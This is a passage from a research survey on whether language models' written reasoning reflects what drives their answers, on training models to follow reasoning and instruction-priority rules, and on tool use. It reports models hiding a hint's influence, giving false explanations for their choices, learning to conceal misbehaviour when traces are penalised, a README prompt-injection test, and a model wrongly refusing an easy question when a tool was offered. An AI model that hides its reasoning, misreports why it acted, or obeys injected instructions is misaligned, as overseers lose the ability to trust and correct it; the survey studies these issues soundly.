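The two scoring methods differ most on the professor hint. One reason is that the second method counts certain keywords as an acknowledgement, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor but claims to have reached the same answer independently can pass the keyword test and fail Claude's. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 traces and argues that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that one number can capture.

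That seems right, given how much the scores for a single model vary. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here with Claude as judge and 94.8% with the other method, against 39% in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The low figure for earlier conversations may be partly an artefact. That hint was influential in only 11% of runs, and models sometimes change their answers by chance. Models switched answers 186 times after the weakest of the six hints, which moved the wrong answer to position (A). If a similar number of the 650 cases were chance switches, then in more than a quarter of them the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

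Young also searched for keywords separately in the traces and the final answers. On average, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of traces and no answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

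Reasoning models seem to be better in this respect. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models. But the type of hint also matters. On logic puzzles, Young, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

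Planting a hint reveals what a trace leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the model used the steps it wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the steps and checking whether the answer changed. They used a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences.

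In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The original percentage was still in the question, so the model evidently relied on its written reasoning.

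In another test, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The last two columns of the table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where they cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
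| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended on its written reasoning for algebra and logic questions, but hardly at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, so written steps can evidently change a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

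Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the steps helped for reasons unrelated to their content. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens but no information, and accuracy didn't improve. When they had a model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the wording.

Larger models often relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Larger models also relied less on written steps when adding 2 to 16 numbers, and reliance fell as the sums got easier. A model that can already do a sum in its activations has less need to write out the steps.

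These tests can't prove that reasoning is faithful, because nobody knows what the model's real reasoning was. A model that gives the same answer after a corrupted step may have ignored the step, or it may have corrected the mistake. Written reasoning can also happen to describe the computation accurately even if the answer doesn't depend on it. The models tested predate training for long reasoning, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

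### Inserting a thought into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) tested reasoning models more directly in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appears in nearly every such list. They then started the model's reasoning trace with a decision to leave Einstein out and let the model continue. In the extreme version, the reason was hatred of humans. In the plausible version, it was that pseudo-scientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted Einstein's name.

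Three models answered 50 such questions 100 times under each condition. The table shows how often the expected item was still in the list.

| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The extreme reasons lowered the share by 73 to 92 percentage points and the plausible ones by 56 to 93. The question was the same each time, so the inserted text must have caused the change. This is strong evidence that a trace can affect an answer. However, the inserted text explicitly stated a decision about the answer, and an ordinary intermediate step in a long trace may have much less effect.

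When a model left the expected item out of a list, Hao and colleagues asked it why. If the reason in the trace was extreme, the models acknowledged it in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. If it was plausible, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 14.2% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3% and Qwen3-235B in 70.9%. Otherwise, the models gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Chat software often deletes old traces before the next turn, which would have made an honest answer impossible. But one reply described the emotional instruction in the model's private "think" section, so at least that model could still read its trace.

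Hao and colleagues found strong activation of directions associated with sycophancy and deception while the models gave these explanations. This doesn't establish an intention to deceive, since a direction that detects a concept may not produce the behaviour. Models also learn from human text to give respectable reasons for a choice, which would exclude hatred of humans. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one was inaccurate too, although there was nothing to conceal. In each case, asking a model why it gave an answer is a poor substitute for reading the trace.

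### How a trace can matter and still be incomplete

The findings from the experiments with hints and those with altered steps are compatible, because a trace can affect the answer while leaving out what affected the trace. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and the model writes an argument for it without mentioning the suggestion. The argument may then lead the model to give that answer. If researchers remove the argument and the answer changes, the reasoning passes the altered-steps test. It still fails the hint test, because it omits the suggestion that influenced the choice of argument.

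Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested how a user's wrong suggestion affected an Anthropic model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The suggestion lowered the model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points when it answered directly after seeing worked examples, and by 21.3 points when it reasoned step by step. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning.

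Written reasoning is incomplete even when nothing suspicious is going on. For example, a scratchpad for an addition problem can record every carry without showing how the model added 8 and 7. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treating written reasoning as a tool for memory and planning rather than a complete account of what led to the answer.

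On this view, a trace should be most informative when a model needs it to solve the problem, which fits the results for algebra and easy science well. The view also implies that controlling the written steps gives some control over the answer when a task is hard for the model, but perhaps very little when the task is easy. And prompts often don't control those steps, as the poor compliance with rules about traces showed.

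### Writing the steps as function calls

Requiring a stricter format can make reasoning easier to check. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, had models write their steps as if they were a log of a Python program. Each step has a name, inputs and an output. To decide whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, the model first writes that the step "sport_for" returns soccer for Cazorla, then that it returns football and rugby for a touchdown, and finally that these sports are inconsistent. The prompt describes the steps and gives sample logs but contains no working code, and the model writes its log without running a program.

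On 23 varied tasks, a Claude Sonnet model averaged 86.4% with this format and 85.5% with ordinary chain of thought. With the format, it did significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two. But four small open models scored 9 to 13 points lower with the format than with ordinary reasoning on a selection of six tasks.

The logs let people locate mistakes. Software could parse more than 99% of the steps, and Cohen and Cohen manually examined the logs that led to wrong answers. In 78% of them, at least one step had a wrong output, such as rugby as Cazorla's sport. In the other 22%, every step was correct on its own, but the model had chosen the wrong sequence of steps or copied a value from the wrong place.

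The format also allowed them to test whether a step behaves like a module. They call a step modular if its output depends only on its stated inputs:

P(output | step, inputs) = P(output | everything written so far)

To test how badly prompting can fail to restrict a step to its stated inputs, one experiment removed one of the two sports from the inputs of the step that compares them. The comparison was impossible from the remaining input alone, yet accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% before the removal. The missing sport was still in the earlier text, where the model could attend to it.

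They then ran the incomplete step in a separate call, put its output back into the log and let the model continue. The output matched the original in only 57% of cases, but final accuracy was still 97.4%. The model often added a second comparison and used that result instead, and this comparison could again draw on the earlier text. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the step was broken.

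Most steps seemed to depend less than this one on text other than their inputs. Cohen and Cohen tested 25 steps from 12 language tasks in a similar way, and only three showed a significant change, one of which may have had another cause. But finding no change in a small sample doesn't show that a step uses only its inputs. On 16 steps with checkable outputs, the model was right 97.5% of the time within a log and 91.0% of the time when it did the step alone, so the surrounding text apparently helped with some of them.

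### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used separate calls from the start. To answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two sub-questions, one about the year each band formed. It then answers each in a new context that doesn't include the original question, and uses the answers (1996 and 2004) to decide. If a user has added a wrong suggestion to the original question, it doesn't reach the calls that find the years unless the model repeats it in a sub-question.

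They compared this with ordinary chain of thought and with sub-questions answered in a single context, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

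Writing the reasoning as sub-questions made the answer depend much more on the steps, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made the model more easily swayed by the suggestion, so one measure of faithfulness improved while the other worsened. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts did better on both measures but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, which is the same loss of information that occurs in pipelines.

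Separate contexts didn't completely remove the suggestion's influence, because the original question is still in the model's context when it writes the sub-questions and the final answer. Because the final answer depends more on the steps, the reasoning is more useful to someone checking the answer, but a mistake in a sub-answer is also more likely to make the final answer wrong.

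## Training experiments that make reasoning follow instructions

Qwen3-32B starts nearly every reasoning trace with "Okay". *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) measured the probability of that first token at 99.89% when the prompt contained no instruction about the trace and 99.40% when it did. Some instructions, such as writing in capitals, have to be followed from the trace's first word. Including them in the prompt made compliant openings more likely, but the combined probability of those openings averaged less than 0.25%.

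The score of a compliant opening would have to rise by about six points to give it an even chance of being chosen. Software can get around this by banning certain tokens, which someone who only writes the prompt can't do. Banning "Okay" and "Alright" as first words raised Qwen3-32B's average compliance from 8% to 25%, and adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 49%.

Fine-tuning can remove a habit such as starting with "Okay" because it changes the weights that produce the token probabilities. It can also change how strongly later positions attend to an instruction. Researchers have trained models to follow instructions about reasoning by having them imitate whole reasoning traces, rewarding whole traces, or correcting single steps.

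### Imitating rewritten traces

Kwon and colleagues, who tested six simple rules for reasoning traces in ReasonIF, also tried to train a model to follow them. They collected GPT-OSS-20B's responses to questions from another dataset and rewrote the traces to comply. Simple programs capitalised letters, deleted commas, added closing phrases and wrapped text in JSON, while GPT-4o handled translations and word limits. Of the rewritten traces, 95% complied.

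Training on 238 of these examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance in traces from 11% to 27%. Compliance rose from 0% to 35% for the rule about capitals but reached only 9% for JSON, and it fell for word limits. Accuracy dropped from 77% to 73%, a difference of 12 questions out of 300, which could be due to chance. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, since the training questions were unlike the test questions.

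At METR, Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh (2026) trained four models in a similar way, using 240 examples each, and tested them on a separate instruction set, CoTControl. Average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The training and test instructions share a rule about capital letters, but leaving it out reduced the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points. The researchers think that so little training must have brought out an ability the models already had.

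The researchers' training examples were poorly suited to teaching a new way of reasoning. The models had solved each problem without any instruction about the trace. The researchers then added the instruction to the prompt and edited the trace to match, so in most examples the instruction hadn't influenced the reasoning. In one test, they told GPT-OSS-120B to put "meow" between all the words of its trace. Before training, the model discussed doing so but never started. After training, it wrote the meows, but the trace contained no coherent reasoning.

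Puerto and colleagues included instructions that sound more like reasoning methods. They had GPT-OSS-120B rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces for school mathematics problems as bullet-point plans, in the voice of Albert Einstein or Jack Sparrow, or as deductive or inductive reasoning. Here too, DeepSeek-R1 had already solved the problems before the rewriting, so a trace rewritten as induction may teach a model to describe a solution as inductive without teaching it to reason inductively.

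In these experiments, models that learned to follow more instructions in their traces followed fewer in their answers. The version of Qwen3-14B that did best on traces followed 68% of the instructions there, up from 38%, but its compliance in answers fell from 90% to 54%. Puerto and colleagues avoided most of this loss by training two removable sets of LoRA weights. The software uses one set while the model writes its trace and swaps it for the other before the answer, which a prompt cannot do. With both sets, Qwen3-14B followed 68% of the instructions in traces and 87% in answers.

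Imitation can also damage traces by accident. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found that reasoning models fine-tuned on questions and answers without traces could lose the ability to produce properly formed traces while still giving plausible answers.

### Rewarding a whole trace

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good traces. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training favours the responses that scored above the group's average. Each response gets an advantage,

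advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

and training raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response accordingly. Suppose two of eight traces comply with an instruction and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the compliant traces get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If a trace follows the rule for 900 words and then breaks it once, all its tokens still get −0.58.

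If all eight traces fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is likely to happen with instructions that models rarely follow. If one trace in 400 complied, only 2% of groups of eight would include a compliant trace.

Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way, with a reward for complying with ReasonIF's instructions. Compliance rose from 13% to 64% overall but stayed at 0% for JSON. For capitals, it averaged 38% with a standard deviation of 29 points across three runs, perhaps because only some runs produced compliant traces early enough. The method did worse on an NVIDIA Nemotron model, where compliance rose only from 8% to 13%.

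*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the usual reward for correct final answers favours traces that help the model reach the right answer, whether or not they validly derive it. In the experiments on role drift, the same kind of reward led a decomposer and a reader to stop performing their assigned roles.

### Correcting a few tokens at a time

A more precise approach is to supervise single steps. Researchers can train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution, usually with labels for the individual steps. The scores show where a trace went wrong without supplying a better step. Yakovleva and colleagues developed a method, edit-based training, that supplies the missing text:

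1. The model answers a question that comes with an instruction about the trace.
2. An editor finds the first place where the response breaks the instruction and replaces as little text as possible. Simple programs edit capitals, commas and word limits, while GPT-5 handles languages, closing phrases and faulty JSON.
3. The model continues from the corrected text, and the old continuation is thrown away.
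4. The editor checks the new continuation and corrects the next violation, up to ten times. If the response still doesn't comply, the researchers discard it.
5. Training raises the probability of the replacement tokens, given the text before them.

In one example, the model is told to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces the beginning with a little Chinese and lets the model continue. If the model slips back into English, the editor corrects it again. Once the model is reasoning steadily in Chinese, it may write the answer in Chinese too, in which case a final edit switches the answer to English. The corrections average less than two tokens.

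The main part of the training loss is

loss = − average of log p(replacement token | text before it)

A replacement token with a probability of 0.25% contributes a loss of 6.0, and one with a probability of 50% contributes 0.7, so the least likely tokens influence training most. A second loss term penalises changes to the model's predictions in the text it wrote after the corrections.

In the offline version, the researchers collect all the edits from the original model before training. In the online version, they keep collecting edits from the model as it improves. The table compares both with other ways of training Qwen3-32B. The first three columns of results show compliance in traces, and the last shows accuracy on olympiad problems given with no instruction about reasoning.

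| Training | ReasonIF | New questions | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 21% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitation of its own corrected traces | 40% | 57% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitation of GPT-5's responses | 92% | 97% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Offline edits | 87% | 97% | 68% | 57% |
| Online edits | 97% | 95% | 34% | 59% |

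Offline edits and imitation used the same set of the model's own corrected traces, but imitation trained the model on every token, whereas the offline method trained it to produce only the corrections. If a trace of 2,000 tokens contains five corrections of two tokens each, the corrections make up 0.5% of what the model imitates, and the rest is text it would have written anyway. Compliance differed most for word limits, where the main correction is to end the trace in time. It was 7% with imitation and 99.9% with offline edits.

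Offline edits still reached 85% on ReasonIF without the penalty for changing other predictions, so the penalty doesn't explain this advantage. It mattered a great deal for new kinds of instruction, though, where compliance without it was only 30%.

The 92% came from training Qwen3 to imitate complete responses that GPT-5 had written to the same kinds of tasks. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's raw traces, so GPT-5 presumably wrote out the reasoning in these responses on request. After this training, accuracy on olympiad problems fell by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues think GPT-5's way of reasoning didn't suit Qwen3, and imitating it disrupted habits that Qwen3 relied on. Imitating Qwen3's own corrected traces caused no such loss, which supports their explanation. A developer who tested only the questions in ReasonIF would have missed the damage, because accuracy on those fell only from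 96% to 94%.

The new kinds of instruction were to put a draft answer between tags, to divide the trace into four labelled sections, or to compare two approaches and choose one. Online edits did much worse than offline edits on these instructions, and their results varied more between runs. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that as the model improves, the online edits mostly correct its last few violations of the six training rules, so it learns those rules very well but learns less about following instructions in general.

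Both accuracy tests left out the instruction about reasoning, so they show that the trained model can still solve problems when it reasons freely, but not how well it solves them while following the instruction. That matters because several earlier attempts to improve compliance made answers less accurate. The Nemotron results (79% for offline edits and 96% for online edits) cover only the six rules used in training.

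### Does the process change too?

Offline edits did best on the instruction to compare two approaches, with 89% compliance. But the instruction required exact labels, such as "Approach 1:" and "Approach 2:", and a model can write those without seriously considering a second approach.

In another experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on a more substantial procedure, in which the model drafts a response in its trace, reviews the draft against the user's requirements and revises it if the review finds a violation. The editor corrected the content as well as the layout, for example by fixing a review that had overlooked a forbidden word. The original model never completed the procedure when told to, while the trained model did so in 92% of responses.

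Instructing the trained model to draft and review improved its answers in some cases. For prompts with one requirement of a kind used in training, the model met the requirement 89% of the time without the instruction and 96% with it. The weights were the same, so the instruction must have caused the improvement, although the margin of error is six points. For single requirements of other kinds, compliance went from 93% to 91%.

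The model had learned to write reviews, but the reviews were poor. Of 631 drafts that broke a requirement, it detected and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine.

A score based on the text can easily miss this difference. Suppose a developer rewards traces for containing "carry the one" and answers for being correct. A model that adds by another method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, could earn the full reward by mentioning a carry it didn't use. The developer would need a faithfulness test to check whether the answer depends on the carry. Yakovleva and colleagues measured compliance and accuracy but don't report a faithfulness test.

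Training that changes how a model writes its reasoning can also make the traces less informative. Puerto and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising traces that revealed misbehaviour could teach a model to hide it instead of stopping it. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, found that even training on mathematical traces rewritten in various personas made traces reveal less about what the model was doing.

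So fine-tuning controls the trace much better than prompting does, and it gives some control of the process when the training corrects the content of the steps. The evidence for control of the process comes from a single experiment on a narrow set of requirements.

### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains the effect of a prompt that already works into a model's weights, so developers don't have to include the prompt every time. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces the method to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022). In the basic version, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher receives the prompt and the question, the student receives only the question, and training makes the student's predictions match the teacher's.

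Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write its own responses, so that it would learn to correct its own mistakes. At each token, training reduces

Σᵥ p(v | student, no prompt) · log [p(v | student, no prompt) / p(v | teacher, prompt)]

where v runs over the possible next tokens. If the student gives "A" 40% and "B" 60%, while the prompt leads the teacher to give them 80% and 20%, the sum is 0.38. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

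They tested the method with system prompts that other researchers had optimised for medical questions and for classifying harmful content. The table shows accuracy on about 500 test questions per task. "Older distillation" trains the student on the teacher's responses instead of the student's own.

| Task and model | No prompt | With the prompt | Older distillation | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
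| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmful content, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Harmful content, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

In every case, training the prompt into the weights worked better than using the prompt. It's odd that a student can outperform the teacher it copies. One possible reason is that the prompt helps more on some questions than others, and a student trained on many questions from the same dataset learns the prompt's typical effect.

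Ye and colleagues also distilled problem-solving advice that the model had extracted from its own earlier solutions. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems was 75.0% without the advice, 79.0% with the best set of advice in the prompt and 80.9% after distillation. These figures measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the model followed the advice. Distillation trains the student only to match the teacher's predictions, which it may do through a different computation.

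A developer can edit a prompt in seconds, but distilling the new version into a model takes another training run. Giving a distilled model its original prompt again can also lower its accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, sometimes because the model got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. The standard method never trains the student with the prompt present, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt returns. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the student's predictions with and without the prompt, the share of correct answers that became wrong once the prompt was added fell by 7.2 percentage points on average.

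### Training models to rank instructions

Training can also teach a model which instructions to follow when they conflict. Geng and colleagues found that separating the system prompt from the user's message doesn't reliably determine which instructions the model follows. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises research showing that writing the order of priority into the prompt helps little.

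Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models in a similar way in 2025. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning on 7,192 examples to train models to reason, before answering, about how the user's request relates to the system prompt.

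OpenAI's researchers define the ranking precisely in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranked instructions allow, and C the set that satisfies the next instruction down. The new set of allowed responses is

B ∩ C if any response belongs to both, and B otherwise

For example, if the system prompt requires JSON and the user asks for French, the model should write JSON in French. If the model then reads a web page with an instruction to use plain text without JSON, it can't follow all three instructions, so it should ignore the web page's instruction.

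Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts with reinforcement learning. A second model wrote, tested and revised messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranked rule, and a short program checked each response. The tasks were easy apart from the conflict, so that a failure would indicate a problem with priorities. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, because a model could otherwise earn rewards by refusing everything.

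Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness to attacks that people adapted to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. Robustness in conflicts between system and developer instructions stayed at 86%. GPT-5-Mini's scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but graders preferred its chat responses to those of OpenAI's o1 in 66% of cases, down from 71%.

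*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) reported gains from training on much stranger examples. In one, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response puts the user's instruction inside the tags without following it. The researchers describe this as teaching the model to treat the higher-ranked instruction as a function and the lower-ranked one as data, which is close to how modules work in ordinary software.

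The researchers measured performance with a conflict as a percentage of performance without one, so a model that gets 80% right without a conflict and 60% with one scores 75%. After training on 9,544 examples, Qwen3.5-9B's average score on tests unlike the training examples rose by 34.3 points and Gemma4-12B's by 19.4. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. A few scores exceeded 100%, meaning the models did better with a conflict than without one, which the researchers count as a fault. They didn't test attacks designed against the trained models.

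In one of their tests, Qwen3.5-9B had to analyse a software repository whose README contained a request to run an installation command. Before training, the model tried to run the command, and the simulated tool blocked it. After training, it summarised the repository and asked the user before running anything.

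## Evidence on tools, code and enforced output formats

Training can make a model more likely to carry out a procedure correctly, but can't guarantee that it will. A developer who needs multiplication to be exact can have ordinary software do it.

### How a tool call works

Suppose a user asks for 7,364 × 5,918 and the developer has described a calculator in the prompt, including its name and inputs.

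1. The model writes a request, such as multiply(7364, 5918), in a format it learned in training.
2. Software outside the model recognises the request, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
3. The software adds the result, 43,580,152, to the sequence as more tokens.
4. The model continues from the longer text and writes its answer.

The calculator returns the exact product of the two numbers in the request, using a method that a programmer chose and anyone can inspect. Everything else still depends on the model. It may answer without calling the calculator, or copy 5,918 as 5,981 and get the exact product of the wrong pair of numbers. It may also receive the right product and write a different number.

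### Letting the model write a program

A tool can also run a whole program. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on code, a few word problems, each with a short Python program that solved it. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it to compute the answer.

In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The question is how many loaves it has left. A suitable program is:

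```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

The interpreter computes 74. In the paper's example of ordinary chain of thought, the model subtracted the returned loaves and got 62. A program can contain the same misreading. If its last line ended in "- returned", it would run without an error and output 62. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, running a program moves the arithmetic from the model to the interpreter but doesn't guarantee that the program describes the problem correctly. The misreading would be easy to find in the program, though, because it is a single minus sign.

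Gao and colleagues compared programs against written reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. All the results are for Codex.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The larger numbers mostly affected the arithmetic. In 16 of the 25 cases examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical for both versions of a problem. Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so most of the remaining failures must come from errors in the programs or from faulty questions.

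The interpreter accounts for most of the benefit. When Codex had to work out its program's output itself, it solved only 23.2% of GSM8K problems. Accuracy also fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought, when the examples used single letters instead of variable names such as "money_left". Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, so Codex must have written worse programs.

In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searching Wikipedia, so that each result can affect the next step. ReAct did better than written reasoning alone at checking claims, but slightly worse on questions that require linking several facts. Toolformer, which Schick and colleagues introduced in 2023, trained a model to insert tool calls into its own text. The training kept only the calls whose results made the following text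 easier to predict. Its main comparisons were with models that had no tools, so they provide little evidence on how tool calls compare with written reasoning.

Faithful Chain-of-Thought, introduced by Lyu and colleagues in 2023, is closest to the program-writing approach. The model translates a question into a program or another formal language, and software derives the answer from the translation. This was more accurate than ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. It also ensures that the answer follows from the written steps, which ordinary chain of thought doesn't. The translation itself still depends on the model's internal computation.

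### Deciding whether to call a tool

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested whether models search the web when it would help. Seven models described 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chats. Each model did this without searching, with a required search, and when free to choose whether to search. Another model scored the factual accuracy of the descriptions from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the score from picking the better of the no-search and required-search descriptions for each entity. The percentages show how often the model searched.

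| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities and scored no better than it did without searching. The last column is an overestimate of what better choices could achieve, because taking the higher of two scores raises the average even if they differ only by chance. But Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither chose case by case.

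Calling a tool doesn't help a model that can't use it properly. Llama 3.2 3B called a calculator on 97% of GSM-Hard problems and solved 2% of them. When researchers limited it to calling the calculator on 20% of the problems, it solved 14%.

A prompt can reduce unnecessary tool calls, but it tends to reduce necessary ones as well. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks ranging from easy sums to ones that were nearly impossible without a tool. When the prompt described tools as expensive and asked for sparing use, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 17 points on easy tasks and 42 points on hard tasks for each reduction of one call per task. An instruction to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to consider first whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because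 it described calls without making valid ones.

Sun and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would fail a task without tools. Given one task the model would fail and one it would solve, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They conclude that models know when they need a tool but don't act on it. "Know" may be too strong, since the probe could be detecting long numbers or invented names, which were common in the hard tasks. The probe was still fairly accurate among tasks of the same difficulty, but those tasks also varied a lot.

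The signal is useful whatever it represents. Sun and colleagues used it to choose the first sentence of the model's response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool," and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7%, a better trade-off than any of the prompts achieved.

Models differ in whether they more often skip tool calls they need or make calls they don't need. On arithmetic questions in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B skipped a needed call in 30.1% of cases, while Qwen3-8B made an unneeded one in 38.2%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant to the request.

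A tool can change an answer without being called, because its description is part of the prompt. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool available and 63.5% when the prompt offered a related tool that the question didn't require. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For one question, it correctly answered "anemometer" without tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast, however, answered every question correctly with the tools available. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers but also prevented some useful calls.

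### When a result contradicts the model

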